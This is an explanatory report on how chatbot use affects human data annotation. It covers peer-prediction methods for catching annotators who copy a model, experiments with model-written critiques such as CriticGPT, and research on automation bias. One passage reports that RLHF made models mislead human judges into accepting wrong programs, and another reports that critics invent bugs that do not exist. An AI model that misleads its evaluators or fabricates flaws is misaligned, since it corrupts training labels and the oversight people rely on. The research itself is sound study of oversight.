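Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) adapted peer prediction for this purpose in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, which later appeared as *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. Peer prediction scores people's answers when nobody knows the right ones by checking how well each person's answers predict other people's. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005 to reward honest reporting.

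Scoring annotators by how often they agree can reward people who don't read the messages. Suppose annotators label messages as toxic or harmless, and only 5% are toxic. Someone who marks everything harmless will agree with a careful colleague about 95% of the time. The correlated-agreement mechanism, from 2016, rewards two annotators when their answers on the same message match, and subtracts a penalty when one's answer on that message matches the other's answer on a different one. The annotator who marks everything harmless agrees about 95% of the time in both cases, so their score averages zero. A careful annotator scores higher because she and her colleague are both responding to what the messages say, so their answers match more often on the same message than on different ones.

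This mechanism fails when two annotators copy from the same chatbot. The chatbot's answer changes from item to item, so the two annotators agree more often on the same item than on different items, as two attentive readers would.

### Taking out the model's own answers

Zhang and colleagues' solution is to compare annotators only on items where the model gives the same answer. They call it the conditioned correlated-agreement mechanism, and it works as follows:

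1. The project asks a language model to label the items, or a sample of them, and stores each answer as Z.
2. It sorts the items by Z. With a plain choice there are two groups, one where the model says A and one where it says B.
3. For each item an annotator has labelled, it picks another annotator who labelled the same item and adds a point if they agree.
4. It picks a different item from the same group that the second annotator also labelled. If the first annotator's answer on the original item agrees with the second annotator's answer on this other item, it subtracts a point.
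5. It averages the results within each group, weights each group by how common that value of Z is, and adds them up.

An annotator's expected score is therefore

$$S=\sum_{k}P(Z=k)\,\big[P(\text{agree, same item}\mid Z=k)-P(\text{agree, different items}\mid Z=k)\big]$$

On a scale with more than two points, two answers count as agreeing if they occur together on the same item more often than expected by chance, so "A slightly better" and "A much better" may count as a match. The project team can identify these pairs from the data.

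Suppose that, on items the model labels A, honest annotators each choose A 60% of the time and any two agree on 70% of items. If we compare their answers on different items, both choose A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both choose B with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they agree 52% of the time by chance. Subtracting this from their agreement on the same items gives an honest annotator a score of 0.70 − 0.52 = 0.18. An annotator who copies the model chooses A on every item in this group. She agrees with an honest annotator 60% of the time, whether on the same item or different ones, so she scores zero. Two copyists always agree in both comparisons, so they also score zero.

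Now suppose the project had not sorted the items, and the model chooses A on half of them and B on the other half. Suppose also that honest annotators' figures for the B items mirror those for the A items. Honest annotators still agree on 70% of items, but their answers to different items now match 50% of the time.

| Pair of annotators | All items together | Only items where the model says A |
|---|---|---|
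| Two honest annotators | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.52 = 0.18 |
| A copyist and an honest annotator | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.60 = 0 |
| Two copyists | 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50 | 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 |

Without sorting by Z, two copyists score two and a half times as much as two honest annotators. Each annotator is compared with a mix of copyists and honest colleagues, so with these numbers copyists outscore honest annotators once they make up more than a fifth of the total. Bonuses for agreement would then reward copying. Sorting by Z removes the advantage because the model's answer is the same throughout each group of items, so repeating it shows no knowledge of the particular item.

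### What the method assumes, and what held

The approach treats human judgement as the standard. It also assumes that the items are broadly similar to one another, that the annotators are too, and that the project can get answers from a model close enough to the one annotators are copying. Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees, each of which requires different additional conditions.

The stronger guarantee covers every way of combining one's own judgement with a chatbot's. It requires that, once the project knows Z, a copied answer reveals almost nothing more about the right answer or about what another copyist will say. No strategy can then beat honest work by more than a small margin.

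The weaker guarantee covers only simple cheating, in which an annotator judges some items honestly and copies or guesses on the rest. It holds as long as, within the groups, two honest annotators are more strongly correlated than two copyists are, and more strongly than a copyist and an honest annotator are.

The researchers checked these conditions on two datasets. One had 3,459 social media comments that five workers had each labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic. The other had 10,461 comparisons between two chatbot answers, each labelled by two ordinary annotators and two experts. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small models from the Gemma, Phi and Mistral families labelled everything three times, which provided two simulated copyists and a separate set of answers to use as Z.

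The strong conditions did not hold. On the comparisons, the answers from every pairing of models remained more correlated after sorting than random answering would explain, even when all three sets came from the same model. This makes sense if a model answers some items consistently and others almost at random. A single answer of A doesn't distinguish the two kinds of item, but two further answers from the same model will agree more often on the items it answers consistently. Real copyists therefore score somewhat above the zero in the worked example.

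The weaker conditions nearly always held, provided that Z came from the same model as the copied answers. The exception was GPT-4 on the comparisons. On the measure of association that Zhang and colleagues use, the correlation between two sets of its answers was about 0.26 after sorting, compared with 0.23 for two people. This exception matters because GPT-4 was probably the model most worth copying, and reward models learn from preference comparisons.

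### How well it finds copyists

Since nobody knows which real annotators cheat, the researchers treated the original labels as honest and replaced some annotators with simulated cheats. Some copied a model on every item, some answered at random, and some gave the most common label 90% of the time. The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen honest annotator scores higher than a randomly chosen cheat. A method no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5.

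When the copyists used GPT-4 on the preference comparisons, the conditioned mechanism reached an average AUC of 0.85. The unconditioned version reached 0.70, as did a simpler method that counts how often annotators agree on an answer that differs from the model's. In the worst tenth of simulations, the conditioned mechanism fell to 0.77 and the others to 0.45 or less, so they ranked copyists above honest annotators more often than not. The conditioned mechanism probably worked despite the GPT-4 exception because copyists never made up more than a fifth of the simulated annotators, so most of them were compared with honest annotators rather than one another.

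Another standard method alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating each annotator's error rate. On the comparisons, it matched or beat the conditioned mechanism for all four of the other models, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.97. Annotators who copy a weak model disagree with the majority and stand out as bad annotators, so a project hardly needs a special test for them. Copyists who all use different models stand out for a similar reason. Across all the datasets and models, the conditioned mechanism's average AUC stayed between 0.78 and 0.94. This consistency is its main advantage when a project's managers don't know what kind of cheating they face.

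The method also requires fairly little querying, since asking the model about half of the items was enough to beat the unconditioned version in nearly every case. If a project doesn't know which chatbot its annotators use, it can calculate the score against several and keep each person's lowest, since an honest annotator should score well against all of them. Zhang and colleagues tried this with annotators who copied from two different models, and it remained the most consistent method. Nobody has published a similar test with the models of 2026. Li and colleagues found that better-liked models are harder to recognise, which is a reason to expect lower detection figures.

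An AUC of 0.85 is useful, but it is weak evidence for dismissing anyone. Suppose 15 annotators out of 100 copy, and the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off strict enough to flag only 5% of the honest annotators would flag about four of them, along with about six of the 15 copyists. Some of those four may have had unusually hard items or unusual tastes. A low score is a better reason to have someone else relabel the items than to end the annotator's contract.

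The score measures whether an annotator's choices contain information that the model's answers lack, which is slightly different from whether she used a chatbot. Someone who makes her own choices and has a chatbot polish her reasons will score like any other honest annotator, which is probably what the project wants. But someone who reads every word and happens to share the model's taste will score like someone who copies the model's answers.

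### Annotators who copy some of the time

Zhang and colleagues' simulated copyists made no judgements of their own. Real annotators may judge the easy items themselves and ask a chatbot about the rest, or use one only at the end of a long day. In the worked example, an annotator who copies a random fifth of her labels scores 0.8 × 0.18, or about 0.14, when paired with honest colleagues. An honest annotator who agrees with the others on 66% of items instead of 70% gets about the same score.

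More data improves detection, but slowly. Annotators in the preference dataset labelled around 180 items each. With one colleague and one comparison item drawn for each label, chance would typically move a score by about 0.05 in either direction. Copying every label lowers an annotator's score by 0.18 compared with honest work, well outside that range, but copying a fifth of them lowers it by less than 0.04, which could be chance.

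Copying is also unlikely to be random, because it is most tempting on long and difficult items, where honest annotators often disagree. If two honest people agree on a hard item hardly more often than chance, honest work on it scores almost nothing, so copying barely lowers the score. The method is therefore least able to detect copying on the items that most need careful human judgement.

An annotator who reads both responses, forms a view and then lets a chatbot's answer sway her is harder still to identify. Her label depends on both judgements at once, so only the stronger guarantee would cover her, and its conditions failed in every dataset. Zhang and colleagues prove that when copied answers share something that Z doesn't capture, blended answers can score higher than honest ones. They conclude that catching this kind of use may take many items with verified answers. Most preference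 items have no answer that can be verified, although a project can check some facts, such as whether a section of a housing act exists.

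## Do model-written critiques help annotators judge better?

Model-written critiques help annotators find more flaws in a single answer. There is much less evidence that they help annotators pick the better of two answers, which is the choice a preference label records. When OpenAI showed annotators critiques of a working program and a broken one, the annotators did not get significantly better at telling which one worked. Critiques also describe flaws that don't exist, and annotators who edit the critiques remove only some of these.

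### Why annotators might need help

Unaided annotators miss errors, so projects that ban secret chatbot use can still have a good reason to offer model output openly. In the deposit example, the annotator could look up Response B's invented citation in a minute or two, but B's confident tone gives her little reason to suspect it. If she picks B, her label helps train the chatbot to produce more citations that look right but aren't.

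*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that on programming tasks, people's error rate in judging a model's answers rose from 31.3% before RLHF to 45.7% after it. The training had raised human approval without necessarily making the answers more correct, and people accepted more of the wrong ones. Models trained on a more accurate reward misled people far less often, which suggests that flaws in the original reward caused much of the problem.

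Critiques could help annotators because checking a reported error is usually easier than finding it. Suppose an answer about a lease cites a nonexistent section of an act. If a critic (a model that writes critiques) reports the error, an annotator with no legal training can check it by looking up the act. But this only works if the critique is easier to judge than the answer. If the critic claims that a court would read the lease differently, the same annotator will find that claim no easier to judge than the answer.

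### Critiques of summaries

The method goes back to two OpenAI projects. The earlier one, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), used summaries that cover one aspect of a passage. One passage describes a quiet king who does all the work himself and turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. When asked about the story's setting, the model described a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention the video game.

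The researchers trained a large language model to imitate critiques that annotators had written of its summaries. They also trained it to write summaries and to predict whether a summary had flaws and whether a critique was valid and helpful. At this stage, the model's critiques were much less helpful than those written by people.

In the main experiment, annotators had to list as many flaws in a summary as they could, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. The summaries came from the model, from a person writing honestly, or from a person who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Annotators worked on each type with or without help, which made six conditions, and six different annotators covered them for each question. Those with help saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by predicted helpfulness, and could adopt any of them with a click.

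Annotators who were shown model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws. They spent only slightly longer, mostly because they had more flaws to write down, and edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. Most of the additional flaws were minor, although annotators also found more serious ones. With help, they criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without it, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

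Lower ratings could mean that annotators judged more accurately, or only that reading eight critiques made them harsher. The deliberately misleading summaries help distinguish these explanations, because their writers had recorded the flaw they hid. Annotators found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The standard error on each figure is about 5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

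The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether the annotators' other criticisms were valid. They accepted 71% of criticisms from annotators with help and 73% from those without. But annotators with help submitted more criticisms, so the number of valid ones per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. These figures imply that the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

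None of this shows that critiques improve preference labels. Saunders and colleagues first tried having annotators compare answers, but found that task harder to work with. The difference between rating and comparing matters because if critiques lower an annotator's rating of both responses by 0.7 points, she still prefers the same one and the label does not change. To improve the label, critiques have to lower her opinion of the worse response by more. Whether they do depends on how serious the flaws are, and eight minor complaints about the better response could easily look worse than one serious complaint about the other.

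### CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a stronger critic, CriticGPT, on code. CriticGPT is a GPT-4-family model that comments on specific lines of a program. The programs were mostly Python code that ChatGPT had written in response to real requests in OpenAI's training data.

Training a critic on ordinary code is difficult because nobody has a complete list of the bugs. Annotators may prefer a critique for its style, or believe an obscure claim they cannot check. The researchers therefore paid annotators to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a code review. They also had the annotators check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

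The annotators then ranked three model-written critiques alongside their own description of the bug. The researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT by ordinary RLHF, with critiques in place of answers. Annotators agreed more often about which critique was better when they knew where the bug was. Critics trained only on unmodified code did far worse in automated tests.

In the best-known result, annotators preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time on programs with naturally occurring errors. The annotators did not know who had written each critique, but they had a description of the known bug. The human critics came from the group that supplied ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, typically spent about 50 minutes on a program, and could run the code. On programs with inserted bugs, annotators preferred the models'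 critiques more than 80% of the time.

Both sets of programs have weaknesses as tests. Annotators had already caught all the natural errors during normal work, so these errors are not a sample of the ones people miss. The inserted bugs are harder to find, but they resemble CriticGPT's training data and may differ from ChatGPT's own mistakes. It is also unclear how well an average annotator represents human ability. McAleese and colleagues expect that some people could beat the critic, and attribute most of the gap between the critic and the annotators to the annotators' shorter reviews, their limited knowledge of some programming libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

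### Invented bugs

CriticGPT also reports bugs that do not exist and overstates how serious some issues are. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly objected that a file in a folder called "/safedir-old" could also pass. It then complained that the function opened files only for reading and that its error messages might reveal sensitive information, but the researchers note that it overstated how serious these two issues were. On another program, written by a person, at least one of its comments described a bug that was not there.

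Longer critiques catch more real bugs but also contain more false claims. To control this trade-off, the researchers had the model generate 28 candidate critiques of each program, and scored each one by adding the reward model's score to a bonus for every passage it criticised. They could then raise the bonus to select longer critiques that miss fewer bugs, or lower it to select shorter ones with fewer false claims.

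Nobody knows which balance between missed and invented bugs is best for collecting preference labels. When a critique misses a bug, the annotator is roughly where she would be without help, but an invented bug can turn her against a sound answer. McAleese and colleagues say that finding the best balance would require collecting data and training a chatbot separately for each setting, which they considered too expensive.

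An annotator can also filter the critique. In the experiment with human-critic teams, annotators received CriticGPT's comments already filled in and could keep, edit or delete them, or add their own. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, but seldom added new ones. Their final critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's and covered the serious problems more completely than critiques by people working alone.

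However, the teams were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone. Deleting a false comment reduces the number of invented bugs, but it cannot reveal a real bug that the critic missed. Annotators may also delete a correct comment because they don't understand it. Annotators preferred the teams' critiques to unaided human ones 60.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for CriticGPT's, a difference small enough to be chance. People working alone still invented the fewest bugs.

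The researchers make a narrower claim for the teams, which is that they catch more bugs than the critic alone when both make the same number of false claims. Suppose the critic's long critique catches eight of ten serious bugs and makes four false claims, while its shorter one catches six and makes two. An annotator edits the long critique until it catches seven bugs and makes two false claims. Her version is better than the shorter critique, but the unedited long critique still caught more bugs. Someone who wants the fewest missed bugs might prefer the unedited critique, while a project that worries about misleading its annotators would probably choose the team.

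### Errors in "flawless" training data

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second annotator gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

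The 24% and 6% figures describe different groups of answers, so they don't show that the critic helped people find four times as many errors. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged as suspicious. If it had flagged a quarter of all the answers, 24% of those would be 6% of the total, the same share that people found without it. The reviewers in the 24% group had also just read an argument that the answer was flawed, and some may have been persuaded of a problem that didn't exist.

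The result does suggest that a project can use a critic to choose which answers to recheck. If a second person rechecked every "flawless" answer, they would read about 17 answers for each poor one, compared with about four if they rechecked only those the critic flagged. The project could then show some of the flagged answers to annotators without the critique, to see whether they found the same problem on their own.

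### Choosing between two answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran an experiment much closer to preference annotation. They collected ChatGPT's solutions to difficult programming competition problems and paired solutions that passed the official tests with ones that failed. Annotators had 20 minutes to say which one was correct and could not run the code. Some saw a critique of each solution.

The critiques made no significant difference. The researchers suspect this was because they used far more computing power to produce the programs than to criticise them. ChatGPT needed many attempts to solve problems this difficult, while the critic had one attempt at each critique and usually missed the bugs. The researchers also used an early critic, without the search procedure that made CriticGPT's later critiques more thorough. A critic from 2026 might do much better, but the programs it would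 judge have also become harder for people to check.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) report a more recent test with human judges in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They recruited 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time as data annotators, and gave them mathematics and English questions too hard for most of them. The participants answered some questions alone. On others, they first saw two worked answers from a language model, or two such answers plus two critiques by the same model. The researchers used a small and a large version of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, and left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong.

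The table shows how often people chose the right answer:

| Questions and model | Alone | With two model answers | With answers and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, small model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| Mathematics, large model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| English, small model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| English, large model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answers. Adding critiques changed accuracy by between −3 and +8 percentage points. The percentages fit 64 questions per row, so with critiques annotators got two, one and five more answers right in the first three rows and two fewer in the last. Across all four rows, accuracy rose from about 62% to 64%, and chance alone could easily produce a difference that small. When Wen and colleagues also had the model criticise its own critiques, accuracy rose in one row and fell in the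 other three.

The paper's interpretation is more optimistic because it compares people with the model. In three of the four rows, people who read the answers and critiques were right more often than the model's critiques were, so they had not simply copied the critics' conclusions. This finding is useful to anyone who wants people to supervise stronger models, but it does not show that the critiques helped.

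Wen and colleagues also ran five tests in which people wrote both the answers and the critiques. Adding critiques raised accuracy in all five, by between 1.6 and 8.1 points. But the advantage shrank to between zero and 4 points when the researchers compared judgments made with critiques to a majority vote among people who had seen only the answers, at a similar total effort. A team that plans to use critiques should therefore consider what it would gain from hiring more annotators. Model critiques cost much less than human ones, so the comparison may turn out differently for them.

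### What a critique does to the reader's judgement

A critique of Response B in the deposit example might contain two claims: that the cited section is missing from the act, and that the answer is careless and a tenant should not rely on it. The first is evidence the annotator can check, while the second favours a verdict without giving her anything to look up. The critique has helped her to judge if she rejects B after searching the act herself. If she rejects it because the critique was confidently worded, her label may be right this time, but she would probably have accepted a false claim in the critique too.

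The critique also affects where she looks. After reading about the citation, she may spend all her time on Response B's legal claims and never notice that Response A leaves out the deadline for disputing a deduction. If a critique doesn't mention a flaw, that is weak evidence that the flaw is absent. Saunders and colleagues found that their models could often tell that a summary was flawed without being able to point out what was wrong, and this gap did not clearly shrink as the models got larger.

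A small study of scientific peer review illustrates the concern, although it did not measure attention. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.1 write a detailed critique, without a rating, of a paper that the machine-learning conference ICLR had rejected in 2025. Four recruited researchers read the critique and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, where 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it. ICLR's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

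Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared critique may have anchored the four readers' ratings near the middle, and that detailed critiques can influence which issues people notice. Both are plausible, but a test with one paper and four readers is too small to establish either. The original reviewers had read the full paper and settled their ratings after hearing from its authors, while only two of the four new readers chose to look at the paper. Nobody recorded which issues the new readers considered. All four found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, though one thought it had made their own work worse and worried that the critique might be biased.

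The critique didn't determine the rating either. ChatGPT gave the paper an 8 when it rated it from the same text. Two readers can agree on a paper's strengths and weaknesses and still disagree about how much each one matters, as annotators do when choosing between a cautious answer and a detailed one.

If the anchoring explanation is right, annotators who read the same critique before labeling an item may make correlated errors, because they all focus on the flaw it mentions and miss another. Projects that collect several labels per item could reduce this risk by giving each annotator a different critique, or by giving at least one of them no critique.

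### From experiments to data collection

The CriticGPT experiments used programs from OpenAI's training data, but McAleese and colleagues did not train a chatbot on labels that annotators had made with critiques. They assumed that catching more bugs would eventually produce a better chatbot, but noted that a critic can remove some human biases from the labels and add new ones, and that a consistent bias could make the trained model worse.

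Google DeepMind also plans to have AI help people supervise other AI systems. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that people will find it harder to supervise systems more capable than themselves, so the company's approach for sufficiently powerful systems does not rely purely on human overseers. This is a research plan for future systems and does not show that the company's annotators read critiques when they label preferences today.

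Some newer research uses critiques to train models directly, with no annotator reading them. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards a critic model when another model's answer improves after revision, partly because human judgements of critiques are expensive and uneven in quality. *EnGRICH* (2026) extracts criteria for a good answer from human-written critiques and uses them to train a reward model that writes its own critique before choosing between responses. It reports improvements on seven reward-model benchmarks.

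## Why do annotators accept wrong suggestions?

An annotator may accept a wrong suggestion because she trusts a machine over the evidence in front of her, because seeing any answer first shifts her own toward it, or because the tool is usually right and she has sensibly stopped checking every item. She may also not know enough to spot the mistake. In an experiment with 2,784 people who checked figures attributed to an AI, participants caught about four in five slips, such as one digit mistaken for another, but under a third of the errors that broke one of the task's rules.

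### Bias, anchoring and reasonable trust

Suppose the project in the deposit example shows the annotator a suggested label, "B is better", and she clicks B. The click alone doesn't show why she chose it.

One explanation is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and discount evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article about algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes a formal definition that covers two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice. For example, an annotator can't find the section of law that Response B cites but picks B anyway because the system recommended it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. If the annotator's dashboard usually underlines doubtful claims and has underlined nothing in Response B, she may never look the section up. *Black Box Warning*, an article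 on language models in medicine, quotes an argument from aviation research that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information.

Anchoring is the pull of a first value or answer on a later judgement. It doesn't depend on respect for machines, because the first answer can come from any source, including a colleague. It can also affect an annotator who rejects the suggestion. On a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", someone who would have chosen "A better" might settle for "A slightly better" after seeing a suggestion of "B much better".

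Following a suggestion can also be the right policy. Suppose the annotator is right on 75% of such items and the tool on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. She is right and the tool wrong on 7.5% of items (0.75 × 0.10), while the tool is right and she is wrong on 22.5% (0.90 × 0.25), so the tool is right in three out of four disagreements. If she always defers to it, she will accept some wrong suggestions but make fewer mistakes than she would alone. This holds only while she has no better evidence. Once she has searched the act and found that the section isn't there, she can infer very little about this item from the tool's average accuracy.

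Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing one factor at a time. If people follow a suggestion more often when they think it came from an AI than when they think it came from a person, anchoring cannot be the whole explanation. This comparison needs care, since people may have good reason to think an AI makes fewer mistakes than a colleague. If people check more when the tool gets worse or checking gets easier, they are probably weighing the tool's reliability against the effort of checking. If they accept a wrong suggestion with the decisive evidence on the screen, reasonable trust does not explain the mistake well.

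### Wrong marks and wrong alerts

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) made that comparison with teachers. Each teacher saw a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark, which they could change. The researchers varied whether the mark was labelled as a person's or an AI's, and whether it was too harsh or too lenient. Silicon Canals reports that 1,339 teachers in Greece took part, and that in one version the work deserved an eight but was given a five. The teachers had all the information in front of them and needed only simple arithmetic to work out the right mark.

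According to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, the gap between the teachers' revised marks and fair ones was 22% larger when a harsh mark was labelled as AI-generated. The mark was the same under both labels, so anchoring alone can't explain the difference. Reasonable trust doesn't explain it well either, because the teachers could check the sum. But if teachers generally deferred to machines, the label should also have mattered when the mark was too lenient, and there it made no significant difference. Perhaps teachers are reluctant to take marks away from a student, whoever awarded them.

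To find out whether a suggestion makes people do worse than they would alone, an experiment also needs a group that works without suggestions. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment that included such a group and tested software that warns prescribers about dangerous prescriptions. Compared with working unaided, correct advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%. If unaided people err equally often in both kinds of case, software like this reduces errors overall when it is right more than about 60% of the time, even though it makes people much worse in the cases where it is wrong. Many of the extra mistakes were omissions, as participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software gave no warning than when they had no software.

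According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. An annotator with a good suggestion tool and a daily quota meets all three conditions by late afternoon. Checking less when errors are rare makes sense, so it is hard to call that a bias. Checking less because of tiredness or overwork is harder to justify, since neither makes the tool more likely to be right.

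### The emissions experiment

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a task much closer to annotation. They paid people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, £1.95 each to check ten greenhouse gas emissions figures. Every screen showed a table from a company report and a question such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" Scope 3 covers indirect emissions along a company's supply chain, other than those from the electricity it buys. Experts had already established the correct values.

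No AI was involved. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, which let them control where the errors fell, and they copied the kinds of mistake that language models had made on the same material. They then randomly varied three things:

- **Early quality.** The suggestions for the first three tables were either all correct or all wrong.
- **Effort.** Some participants only had to mark a suggestion as incorrect, while others also had to enter the correct value.
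- **Bonus.** Half the participants learned that the most accurate 10% would earn an extra £0.75.

Everyone then checked the same seven tables, which had four wrong suggestions and three correct ones. Only these tables counted towards the results. Accuracy was the share of suggestions a participant judged correctly. Correction was the number she marked as wrong, rightly or not. Undercorrection was the share of wrong suggestions she accepted, and overcorrection was the share of correct ones she rejected.

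Participants rejected fewer suggestions when they had to enter another value to do so. They accepted more wrong values, as the researchers had predicted, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% for people who only had to click, but this difference was not significant in a regression that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent.

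Beck and colleagues chart the other effects without giving percentages in the text, but simple arithmetic shows how these results are consistent. If undercorrection rose by 3 percentage points and overcorrection fell by 9, accuracy across four wrong and three correct suggestions would rise by about 2 points. The extra work may have helped by making people look for a replacement. Someone who doubts a correct figure but cannot find a better one in the table has good reason to keep it.

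Whether the first three suggested values were correct or wrong had no meaningful effect on how people treated the next seven. They may have checked each table afresh, or they may have arrived with a firm opinion of AI that three examples could not shift. The paper describes no feedback on these first answers, so a participant who missed the early errors had no reason to lower her opinion.

The bonus made little difference either. It may have been too small, since its expected value was about 7.5 pence for a participant with an average chance of reaching the top tenth. Or participants may already have been doing their best, in which case more money wouldn't have improved their performance.

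How often participants caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of misspelled or invented values, such as those with confused digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of errors that broke a definition in the instructions. For one BlackBerry table, just 21% of participants recognized that the suggestion was correct, which required knowing that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions in two ways.

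Right and wrong answers both took 55 seconds on average. If people had missed errors because they accepted suggestions without looking, the wrong answers should have been faster. A few people may still have rushed, but together with the 31% figure, the equal times suggest that many participants looked at the table and did not know what was wrong. Those people would probably have made mistakes without any suggestion too. The experiment had no unaided group, so it can't confirm this or measure over-reliance, which means doing worse with a wrong suggestion than with none. It only measures how often people accepted wrong suggestions.

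### Who missed the errors

A week before the task, some participants answered six survey questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with less favourable views rejected more suggestions, accepted fewer wrong values, and were more accurate overall. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

The researchers measured these attitudes but could not assign them at random. People who are sceptical of AI may also read more carefully or be more comfortable with tables of figures, and the regression could not control for every such difference. The survey covered only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants. The other 1,554, or 56%, joined later because too few people had come back for the second part. They performed much like participants with favourable attitudes, but without survey answers their results add nothing to the evidence on attitudes. Beck and colleagues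 point out, however, that these are the people an ordinary project would recruit.

The mix of suggestions also favoured sceptics. Four of the seven were wrong, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 57% and one who accepted everything 43%. If nine in ten suggestions had been correct, those scores would have been 10% and 90%. Sceptics also rejected more of the correct values, so at least part of their advantage may come from readiness to reject rather than better judgement. If a project with a good suggestion tool recruited only sceptics, it might catch more of the tool's errors but still end up with less accurate labels.

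In 2025, Beck, Eckman and colleagues described the behaviour of people who favour automation as "dangerous overreliance". In the version they published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* (2026), they write only that these participants accepted incorrect suggestions more often. The later wording is fairer, because nobody knows how the same people would have done unaided.

General opinions about AI may not predict what people do with a particular suggestion. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, reports that the Greek teachers' opinions of AI didn't match how they responded to its suggestions.

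### Pre-annotation and shared errors

Researchers worried about this problem long before chatbots. Since at least the early 1990s, linguists have sped up labelling by having people correct labels proposed by software, a practice called pre-annotation. The makers of the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English text with grammatical labels, reported in 1993 that labelling from scratch took twice as long as correcting the software's labels and produced about 50% more errors. Later projects found drawbacks. For example, when software had already marked some of the names in a text, annotators tended to overlook the ones it had missed, an omission error.

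*Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010) looks at what happens to errors in suggested labels. Two annotators labelled 50 sentences from the Penn Treebank by part of speech without help. Later they labelled the same sentences again, this time by correcting a program's suggestions. Half the sentences had suggestions from a program that was 96.4% accurate, and the rest had suggestions from one that was 81.6% accurate.

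The weaker annotator improved from 94.1% to 97.1% with the good program, and from 94.6% to 95.2% with the poor one. The stronger annotator did not improve with the good program, and fell from 98.1% to 95.8% with the poor one. Fort and Sagot found those mistakes so obvious that they attributed them to lapses in concentration, and both annotators said they had concentrated harder without suggestions. These numbers are only an illustration, because the study had two annotators and 25 sentences in each condition, and the annotators were seeing every sentence for a second time.

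The suggestions barely changed the number of errors the stronger annotator made, but they did change the type. Without suggestions, the errors were fairly random. With the good program, the annotator repeatedly copied its mistake of labelling past participles as adjectives.

This matters when a project collects several labels for each item and takes a majority vote. Suppose that annotators working alone are wrong 20% of the time, independently of one another. A tool then shows everyone the same suggestion, which is right on 90% of items. With its help, annotators are wrong on only 5% of the items where the suggestion is right, but on 60% of those where it is wrong. These invented figures give the following error rates:

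| Votes per item | Working alone | With the shared suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20.0% | 10.5% |
| Three | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| Five | 5.8% | 6.9% |

The suggestion nearly halves each person's error rate, but with five votes per item the project would do better without it. Extra votes cancel out independent mistakes but not correlated ones. As the number of votes rises, the unaided error rate approaches zero, while the assisted rate approaches the tool's own 10%. Real annotators' mistakes are never fully independent, because some items mislead nearly everyone, so the advantage of working without the suggestion would be smaller in practice.

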